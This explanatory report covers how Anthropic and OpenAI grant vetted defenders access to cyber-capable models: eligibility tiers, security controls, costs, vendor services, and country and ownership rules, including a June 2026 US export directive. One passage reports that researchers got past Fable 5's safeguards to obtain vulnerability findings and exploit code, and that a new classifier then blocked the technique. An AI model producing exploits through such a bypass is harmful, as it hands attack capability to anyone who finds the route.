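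Anthropic publishes much more about Red Team Access, but it also keeps part of the decision private. It can refuse an applicant who has everything on a list. In October, Anthropic gave general reasons for refusing an organisation, such as a main business outside cyber defence or a legal environment that makes access risky, but it did not say how it weighs them. It also does not say which certificates count besides those it names.

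A testing firm can learn from Anthropic's rules that it doesn't qualify, but it may have to apply to OpenAI to find out whether it qualifies there. OpenAI's approach leaves more room for an unusual applicant with a good case. It also gives impostors less information, whereas a criminal group can read Anthropic's lists, work out which item would be easiest to obtain and prepare accordingly.

Identity checks can also stop real defenders for reasons unrelated to their professional standing. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a forum user reported having had access since April on a work account that could not use OpenAI's required security settings. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, the user opened a personal account and completed Persona's check, but was still told the account was unverified or ineligible. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification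 for TAC*, Alenezi, who described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter, reported that his ID check kept failing and restarting.

Two complaints don't show how common such failures are, and outsiders can't verify either one. But OpenAI has acknowledged a larger technical problem in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected individual Blue users and asked them to reapply, without promising to restore it.

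### Three applicants under the CVP rules

Suppose a large publicly traded bank wants Red Team Access for its in-house testers. It passes business verification with its legal name, address and registration number. The cybersecurity section of its latest annual report meets the security program requirement, so the bank doesn't need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The bank also names the team and its lead, gives the team's headcount, and confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

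Last, the bank must prove the team's skill. Even if no tester holds a certificate and the bank forbids them to publish, it can submit a redacted report of an internal test. This meets the remaining requirement for an ordinary company, and the bank hasn't had to obtain anything new. If the bank counts as a critical infrastructure operator because it processes payments, it must also send its sector registry listing. Once approved, the bank can give access only to members of the team named in the application.

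Suppose a two-person testing firm registered eight months ago. Both people hold OSCP, the firm's website describes its services, and a client has agreed to give a reference. The firm meets every requirement on the list for smaller firms except "Business registration at least one year old", so it could apply in four months.

The firm can avoid the age rule if it has a recent CVE credit in its own name. That credit alone meets the criteria for established firms, which include no minimum age. A credit that a founder earned personally before starting the firm wouldn't help, because it doesn't match the applicant's name. Joining FIRST wouldn't help either, because the seven-month process would finish three months after the firm's first anniversary.

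In the meantime, the firm can have Defense Access, because Anthropic publishes no age requirement for that tier. Its approval would cover only its own code and systems and independent bug bounty work. Before the firm could use the model for a client, Anthropic would have to approve its testing business as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm would still need this approval after obtaining Red Team Access, so meeting the evidence list does not by itself let a testing company use the model for client work, its main business.

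The last applicant is an independent researcher who has published serious findings but has no company. The researcher passes the identity check with a paid plan, a passport and, if Anthropic asks for one, a selfie, and describes the work. This qualifies the researcher for Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real. The researcher can't get Red Team Access, which is for "Organizations only". CVE credits don't help, because Anthropic doesn't consider the evidence lists for individual applicants.

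The researcher could register a company and find a new flaw on the company's behalf. That single credit might be enough for the company to meet the criteria for established firms, even though the same person would be doing the same work. Without such a credit, the company could try the criteria for smaller firms, but these require two certified testers, so a one-person company would not qualify however long it had been in business.

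OpenAI would also limit the researcher to its lower tier. The bank and the two-person firm could both ask for Red, but we can't predict from OpenAI's published rules whether either would get it.

### Skill, honesty and size

OSCP is fairly direct evidence of skill, since a person has to break into real machines to pass. But it is an intermediate qualification, and having two holders on staff doesn't show that a firm can safely test a bank's payment system. A detailed test report can show more, but an in-house team writes and redacts its own, so Anthropic has less to check independently.

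A CVE credit shows that someone found a real flaw and told the people responsible. How much skill it shows depends on the flaw, which may be trivial or may have taken months of research to find. AI is also making credits easier to earn. Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, so a firm may now need less expertise to find a creditable flaw than it did a few years ago.

Honesty is much harder to test. A criminal can pass the OSCP exam, and a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can employ a dishonest tester. FIRST comes closest to assessing character, because sponsors have to discuss trust with the candidate and put their names to a recommendation. But FIRST is mainly for incident response teams, and its compulsory checks cover things like the team's mandate, whom it serves and its code of conduct, which reveal little about whether the team can carry out an attack. A client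 reference can show that someone trusted a firm with their systems, though the firm chooses which client to ask. Anthropic requires Red Team applicants to run background checks on staff, but relies on the applicants' own statements that they do.

Several of the other items mostly reflect an organisation's size. An annual report with a cybersecurity section shows that a company has reporting duties and staff to meet them, and a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders for a year shows that it has a budget. Such items make it more likely that the organisation is real, has something to lose and would notice misuse. They don't show that its testers are better or more honest than independent researchers.

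The main argument for asking for credentials is that they make deception harder. An impostor can write a convincing description of a testing business in minutes. Getting into a public registry, obtaining certificates for two people or persuading two FIRST members to sponsor an application takes longer and leaves records. The one-year rule makes it harder to set up a company just to gain access. These requirements would not stop a patient state agency, but they would probably deter many ordinary criminals, who have other ways to get AI tools.

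Critics can reply that the lists reward organisations for what they have already bought. The bank in the example spends almost nothing on its application because it produced the annual report for other reasons. The two-person firm would have paid $3,498 for both testers to take the basic OSCP course and exam, and would still have to wait. The fee is modest for a business that sells penetration tests, so the larger obstacles are the firm's age and the need for a second certified person.

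The CVE route weakens this criticism, because a small firm can meet the requirement without paying for membership or accreditation. It also weakens the protection that the other credentials provide, because an established firm needs only one item on the list. A firm with one minor CVE credit therefore meets the same requirement as a firm that has passed a CREST assessment, and Anthropic has not published how its reviewers tell the two apart.

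Applicants with stronger evidence sometimes face stricter rules. An independent researcher with ten years of credited findings has shown more skill, and has reported flaws for longer, than a new company with one credit. Anthropic may still have reasons to prefer the company, which can control devices, check its staff and take responsibility for a contract. A developer could address these supervision concerns by requiring the researcher to work through a university, a nonprofit or a bug bounty company. It could also let founders count credits they earned before registering their firm, if the CVE entry matches the founder's verified identity.

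## Security conditions, cost and access through vendors

Someone who steals an approved user's login gets the reduced safeguards without passing any of the checks. Anthropic therefore attaches security conditions to each CVP tier, and some genuine defenders cannot meet them.

### Security controls by tier

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic asked organisations applying for Defense Access to attest that they used multi-factor authentication and replaced their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in. People often leave keys in scripts and shared files, where a thief can copy them. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen key works.

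The rule becomes stricter on 15 December, when organisations will need multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a passkey or a physical security key. A thief can use a fake login page to capture a code sent by text message and immediately enter it on the real site, but a passkey works only on the real site. Anthropic will also stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a trusted system, such as the organisation's cloud provider, and receives a short-lived credential.

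| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys | Seven-day limit; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December | Seven-day limit; none in Claude Console | Seven-day limit; none in Claude Console |
| Company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | No | Yes | Yes |
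| Single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection | No | No | Yes |

The Defense Access conditions are easy to meet for staff who use Claude in a browser. Most recent phones and laptops can create passkeys, and these users don't need API keys. The December rule is harder to meet for a utility whose former contractor wrote a script that calls the model from an old server. Someone has to set up an identity system and rewrite the script, and the utility may not employ anyone who can do this.

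The Red Team conditions are a bigger obstacle for small testing firms. If testers work on their own laptops, the firm has to buy and manage new ones. Outbound network controls restrict which outside addresses a computer can contact, so someone must update the settings for each client. A volunteer response team drawn from several employers may have no single organisation that controls its devices or can run background checks.

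Anthropic's software enforces some of these conditions. For example, a Claude Console workspace stays inactive until its key settings comply. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for other conditions, such as background checks.

### Plans and user limits

Customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can get only Defense Access. On a Team plan, every user gets it, and the administrator cannot limit it to security staff. If a town's water department and library share one Team account, the librarians get the reduced safeguards too. To prevent this, the town would need a separate account for the water department or a plan that lets it assign access by role or workspace.

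Red Team Access is limited to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25. In Claude Console, every administrator counts towards the limit, including those who do no testing, which leaves fewer places for testers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose CVP access until the number of users is back within the limit.

### Data retention

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company keeps these records because an attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, and checking each request separately and then discarding it would miss the pattern. The records also help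 Anthropic notice when someone is using a customer's stolen credentials.

These records can be sensitive. A security team's prompts may include network maps and unpatched flaws, and a clinic investigating an infected computer might paste in logs that contain patients' names. Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a clinic needs a contract with companies that handle patient data on its behalf. Anthropic directs customers with such a contract to a separate list of configurations in which they can use these models.

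Some organisations are exempt from retention for Mythos or Fable, and Anthropic lets them use the CVP for internal work without retention. The exemptions are a temporary step towards Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was not generally available by 2 December. Under that system, customers can keep the records in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still check for misuse, but the customer's staff can review anything those systems flag.

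Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers. It consulted every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide and a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. The system suits organisations with cloud administrators and compliance staff. Anthropic does not charge for it, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfers. A clinic that wants to do its own reviews also needs someone qualified to do them.

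Retention also affects which cloud services customers can use. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, does not yet support the human review of safety flags that the CVP requires by default. In early December, only organisations with a retention exemption could use the CVP there.

OpenAI introduced a similar policy on customer data in August, The Stack reported. The company also closely monitors organisations with Daybreak Red, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*.

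### What a small utility or clinic would pay

In July, Anthropic described the CVP as free to join, so the main direct cost is using the model. That cost has fallen since the spring. In June, Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at less than half the rate for Mythos Preview, and in November it cut the price by another 20%, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Text that the model rereads from a cache (a temporary store) costs $0.20 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 has the same rates.

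Suppose a small water utility pays by the token through Claude Console. The workloads here are invented. The utility has 50,000 lines of its own code and configuration, or 600,000 tokens at about 12 tokens a line. In a monthly check, the model reads all of it 20 times and writes 1 million tokens of analysis. Staff also use the model to investigate ten suspicious files or logs a week.

| Work | Input | Output | Cost each time | Times a year | Cost a year |
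|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration check | 12 million × $8 = $96 | 1 million × $40 = $40 | $136 | 12 | $1,632 |
| Investigation | 0.5 million × $8 = $4 | 0.02 million × $40 = $0.80 | $4.80 | 520 | $2,496 |
| Total | | | | | $4,128 |

A small clinic writes almost no code. If it investigates two serious alerts a month, and each uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it pays $20 per alert ($16 for input and $4 for output), or $480 a year.

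The real bill could be several times higher or lower. If 19 of the 20 readings in each monthly check come from the cache, the input cost falls from $96 to about $7, not counting any charge for filling the cache. But CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost roughly twice as much per task as its predecessor.

Staff time probably costs much more than tokens. If each monthly check produces 20 findings that take two hours each to verify and fix, and each investigation takes half an hour, the utility needs 740 staff hours a year. At $60 an hour, that costs $44,400, more than ten times the model bill. Many local governments report having fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

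### OpenAI's subsidy for frontline defenders

On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, much more than any of these bills (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with limited security resources can seek help.

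OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. It started with the United States and said it intended to add partner countries within weeks. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure.

The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out. At Anthropic's prices, the utility in the example would use $2,064 of model time in six months. If OpenAI's models cost twice as much and half the money went on training and support, the remaining $500 million would still cover about 120,000 such utilities for six months. Credit is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint. OpenAI also has to find and verify these organisations, and someone has to act on what the model finds.

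The program addresses the staffing problem through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares threat warnings and helps with security incidents at thousands of US public organisations, including utilities, hospitals and schools. The pilot gives a first group of government and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, guided training, and practical help confirming flaws and deciding what to fix first. At launch, OpenAI had not said how large the group was. Many organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*.

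The available figures are a poor measure of how much help has reached these defenders. At launch, OpenAI reported that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used Daybreak, but this total included security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. OpenAI also said that utilities serving more than half the US population had attended a meeting that week, but attendance doesn't show that they used the models.

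An earlier, much smaller offer provides better evidence of use. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI said teams used this support to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. It did not say how many teams took part or how many flaws they fixed.

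### Anthropic's credits and infrastructure program

In June, Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, StateScoop reported. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, so the fund could pay for 150 grants of that size. The program could also include large special districts that support power and water.

In October, an agreement with the General Services Administration, a US federal purchasing agency, took 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the developer service, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the discount also covered state, local, tribal and territorial governments. If it applies to Mythos and the town owns the utility in the example, the utility's annual model bill would fall from $4,128 to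 $2,477, but a private clinic would still pay full price.

On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. The company acknowledged that Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The program focuses on operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as pumping water.

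Anthropic supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect critical infrastructure, and those companies find and fix flaws for their customers. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners, including the industrial security specialists Dragos and Nozomi Networks, the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, and large consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte. Anthropic did not say whether partners would get the models free or who would pay for computing.

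Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods work. The company has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states and to large infrastructure operators. Like OpenAI's attendance figures, the number of offers does not measure results.

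### Managed services and products

A vendor can pass on the benefits of a restricted model without giving its customers access to it. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that users with direct access pose the greatest risk, because they can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Customers who receive only patches or security alerts have much less opportunity to do so.

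The CVP's rules distinguish three ways to serve customers:

- In a managed service, only the vendor's staff use the model. Anthropic accepts applications and aims to decide in about a week.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model, such as a scanner that returns suggested patches, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications in October. By 2 December, it was accepting them for Defense Access, provided data retention was on.
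- In an unconstrained product, such as a security chatbot, customers can prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

A vendor already in the CVP must seek approval for each service or product, naming a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic can remove a vendor that serves customers without approval.

OpenAI allows managed services and product integrations through its partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), dated 10 August, names 16 partners, including IBM, Cisco and the security firm Sophos. Partners can use Blue or Red for client work but keep control of the model. By early September, partners had announced more than 35 products and services. These could reach many organisations, but the number of products doesn't show how many customers use them or whether any of those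 customers are small utilities.

### How a vendor could serve a town

Suppose a town's water utility serves 9,000 people and has one IT employee. It hires an industrial security company that has Defense Access and approval for a managed service. The job could go as follows:

1. The town and the vendor sign a contract that lists the systems the vendor may examine. The town does not apply to Anthropic or meet any of the CVP's security conditions.
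2. The IT employee sends copies of the firewall and remote-access settings, and of a program that passes meter readings to the billing office. The vendor does not connect the model to the pumps.
3. The vendor's analyst uses Mythos to look for weaknesses. The model finds that a former contractor can still log in remotely with only a password. It also finds that a malformed meter reading could let an intruder take over the billing server.
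4. The analyst confirms the billing flaw on a test copy, discards several false alarms and writes a report with a suggested patch.
5. The town closes the contractor's account that day. It backs up the billing server and installs the patch when the office can do without the system.
6. The vendor checks that the malformed reading no longer works.

Patches from large software suppliers would not have removed either weakness.

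Defense Access is enough for this job because the analyst only confirms flaws on copies. If the town wanted the vendor to stage an attack on the live water-control system, the vendor would probably need Specialized Access, which requires a long review.

A flaw in a pump controller would also take longer to fix. The manufacturer might have to write the patch, and operators might have to run the pumps by hand while installing it. Sabin noted that it was unclear how partners in Anthropic's infrastructure program would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities.

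The town gives up some control over its data. Anthropic limits the CVP's retention exemption to internal use, so the vendor's exemption may not cover client work. Anthropic may keep the town's firewall settings for 30 days or more, and the town should know this before it signs the contract.

If the job takes 40 hours at $200 an hour, labour costs $8,000. The model adds $136, assuming it does as much work as in the monthly check above. Free model credits would cut the total by less than 2%, so a subsidy meant to help this town would need to pay for the analyst as well.

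### Wider reach and the effect on competition

Access through a vendor protects a utility that might never manage its own access. It also saves the developer work, since one reviewed vendor can serve hundreds of towns. The vendor's analysts gain experience with each town. But the vendor decides which customers to take on, and a town that cannot pay stays unprotected unless a government, a nonprofit or the developer covers the cost.

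Admission also helps vendors sell their products. OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* invites companies to "create differentiated offerings", meaning products that stand out from their competitors'. Escape, which sells automated security testing, advertises that its CVP membership gives it verified access to frontier capabilities for its research.

Vendors outside the programs noticed the disadvantage early. In May, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported complaints from industrial security companies. Anthropic later admitted some companies in this field to Project Glasswing, including Nozomi and Dragos. *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Nozomi would use the models in its own platform to find flaws in industrial systems. Both companies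 became founding partners of the infrastructure program in October.

These cases show that vendors value admission, but they do not show that excluded rivals have lost customers. A rival can still use public models to review a utility's code and settings. It is at a disadvantage mainly on work that the safeguards block, but it could lose a contract if the customer wants the same company to do that work too.

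For a town with few vendors, the benefit of access probably outweighs the harm to competition, provided other qualified vendors can join soon. The CVP's managed-service route makes this possible, with published conditions and a target of about a week once a vendor is in the program. OpenAI contacts companies whose plans it considers a good fit but does not promise admission or a timeline, so a rival there may wait longer without knowing why. Even under the CVP, admitted vendors are not all on equal terms, because partners in the infrastructure program also get access to Anthropic's engineers and threat research.

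## Country, ownership and nationality rules

An applicant with certified testers and good security controls can still fail because of its country. People often confuse four separate tests: where the user is (location), who controls the company (ownership), what citizenship its staff hold (nationality), and whether a government could force the company to hand over its access (compelled access).

The tests exclude different people and companies. A security firm in Singapore with a majority owner in Shenzhen passes a location test but may fail an ownership test. A Russian citizen who works for a French-owned utility in Lyon passes both of those tests but might fail a nationality test. A telephone company in a country that both developers serve could still fail a compelled-access test if the local security service can lawfully demand its passwords.

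### What each developer requires

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, make its list of supported regions part of its business contracts. Claude.ai users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in September 2025 that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were among those without access.

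OpenAI also lists the countries where customers may use its developer service, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. In June 2026, the list left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. It included all 54 African members of the United Nations, so defenders in poorer countries mostly face practical barriers rather than a formal location rule.

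The two companies differ most on ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) barred organisations whose owners subject them to control from a place Anthropic does not serve, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. For example, if a Beijing company owns a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a hospital software firm in Munich, the Munich firm is barred even if all its staff are German. A 40% stake would be below the threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse the firm if that stake gave the Beijing company control.

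An Anthropic executive estimated the cost of this rule at the low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

OpenAI has no published rule of this kind. In July 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that OpenAI blocks direct use from within China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its tools elsewhere. OECD's *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) identifies customers in Singapore that belong to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies for alleged military ties, but the sales were legal. These reports concern OpenAI's ordinary services and don't show that any of the three has access to Daybreak.

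Neither developer publishes a citizenship requirement for its defender program. In December, Anthropic asked for photo ID only from the person applying for an organisation, so it would not learn most users' citizenship from the application. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity and trust checks, risk and intended use among the factors in its decisions, but does not mention citizenship or ownership.

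Since October, Anthropic's published reasons for refusing an organisation have included the possibility that someone could compel it to give up its access. The company had already explained in its 2025 announcement that companies controlled by authoritarian states can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find these hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. The ownership rule is partly a substitute for a compelled-access test, since a reviewer can look up a shareholder in a company register but can't easily estimate the chance of a secret order.

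| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Binding list of supported regions (November 2026) | List of supported countries (June 2026) |
| Ownership | No control from unsupported regions, including any holding above 50% (since 4 September 2025) | No published bar; serves certain Chinese-owned companies outside China (July 2026) |
| Nationality | No published requirement (2 December 2026) | No published requirement (June 2026) |
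| Compelled access | One factor in decisions (October 2026) | No specific test published; "risk considerations" are a factor (June 2026) |

US sanctions apply in addition to these tests. Anthropic's November terms prohibit customers from giving access to any person, organisation or country under US sanctions.

### The directive of 12 June

In June 2026, the US government briefly imposed a nationality test much broader than any rule the companies had written. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

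Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had regularly sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to restrict sales to specific customers in China. This letter required a licence for everyone in the world who was not American.

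Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in countries of concern.

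According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to send the models out of the United States, move them from one foreign country to another, transfer them within a foreign country, or release them to a foreign person inside the United States. US law calls the last of these a deemed export.

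Lawyers questioned the order's breadth and legal basis. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to foreign persons elsewhere, such as a bank analyst in Toronto. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

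Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that access to a model might amount to a release of the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat model access as a deemed export.

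On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Why Anthropic disabled the models for everyone

Although the order did not bar Americans, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. An internet address suggests which country a user is in but doesn't establish the user's nationality.

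This explanation is most convincing for Fable 5, which was open to the public. Only a few Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, so Anthropic could have asked each for a list of its American staff. It couldn't have collected and checked those lists on a Friday evening, but it might have been able to use them to restore partial access within days.

Lutnick gave no details of the security concern in his letter. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

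Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that "is informed" letters don't need the review by other departments that licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

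### Early users who kept Mythos Preview

The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Some early Glasswing members could therefore keep using Mythos Preview, the older model from April. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, confirmed they still had it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

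The two confirmed cases show that how a defender fared depended partly on which model version it was using. A security team that moved to the newest model, normally the sensible choice, could end up worse off than if it had stayed with the old one. Two cases are too few to show how many of the roughly 200 Glasswing members kept the preview.

### The approval of 26 June and the end of the controls

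Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered "their foreign national employees" and Anthropic's own, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

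The words about foreign employees were essential, because an American company is not a foreign person and the original order affected it mainly through its foreign staff. If Lutnick had approved only the companies, each would have had to divide its security team by citizenship before using the model again. Under the exemption, the Commerce Department in effect relied on employers to supervise their staff, whatever their citizenship.

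Fable 5 stayed offline, and organisations outside the list remained under the controls. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, shared the partners' names with the government and called the arrangement a short-term step.

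On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the decision rested on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

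The government kept a say over who could use the strongest tools after the formal controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach some partners. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to more Glasswing members, including those abroad. In October, it was again working with the government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the United States and elsewhere.

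### An Indian engineer at a US hospital

Suppose a hospital in Ohio had Mythos 5 when the directive arrived, and one of its security engineers was an Indian citizen on a work visa. She lived in Ohio, the hospital was American, and the model ran on American computers, so nothing appeared to leave the country.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Giving controlled technology to an Indian engineer at her desk in the United States therefore counts as exporting it to India.

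Under ordinary export rules, the country matters because many items need a licence for some destinations and not for others. If the engineer had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the export would count as going to Canada. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence for every country, so the change would have made no difference. But if she had become a permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer be a foreign person and the order would not cover her.

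The table assumes, as the Commerce Department did, that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

| Period in 2026 | American colleague | Indian engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Can use Mythos 5 | Can use Mythos 5 |
| 12 to 26 June | The order doesn't bar her, but the model is off | Anthropic needs a licence, and the model is off |
| 26 to 30 June, hospital on the approved list | Can use it once Anthropic restores access | The same, because the exemption covers foreign employees |
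| 26 to 30 June, hospital not on the list | The order doesn't bar her, but the model is off | Anthropic needs a licence, and the model is off |
| After 30 June | No licence needed; Anthropic decides whether the hospital has access | The same |

If Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, the hospital would have had to stop the engineer from using it while her American colleagues still could. The order covered the models but did not mention their answers, so a colleague could probably have used the model to scan the hospital's network and given her the results. But she could not have used it herself to investigate an attack, even if she was the only person on duty.

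Hospitals don't normally sort their security staff by citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of people who use AI.

In December, the engineer's citizenship would not affect her access under the CVP's published rules. If Anthropic approved the hospital for Defense Access, its administrator could include her. But if a Chinese company bought 60% of the hospital, the whole team, including the Americans, would lose eligibility.

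### The case for country rules

Country rules address the risk that an approved user will pass an exploit to someone else, which identity checks can't prevent. The developer can then cut off the user but can't take back the exploit. Such transfers are harder to investigate and punish when the user is in a country whose courts and police won't help. A foreign subsidiary can also hide who benefits from the work, which is why Anthropic extended its rule from location to ownership.

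The June episode offers little evidence that excluding foreigners prevents diversion. Lutnick's later letters cited an evaluation of diversion risk, but a way around the public model's safeguards triggered the episode, and an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, regardless of the user's nationality.

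The technique may also have offered little worth diverting. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company, so keeping Chinese users away from Fable 5 would not have denied them that ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and it doesn't show that the full Mythos model was harmless in the wrong hands, because Mythos could do far more than the technique revealed.

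Governments can compel companies to give them access, which is a stronger reason to look at governments as well as applicants. An honest company may pass every check and still have to obey such an order from its own intelligence service. This supports testing which laws an organisation works under and who controls it. It gives less support to testing staff citizenship, because an Indian engineer in Ohio works under American law and for an American employer. In the June episode, the American government made Anthropic withdraw access. It was the only government known to have used compulsion, and the episode didn't involve a foreign government demanding access to a model.

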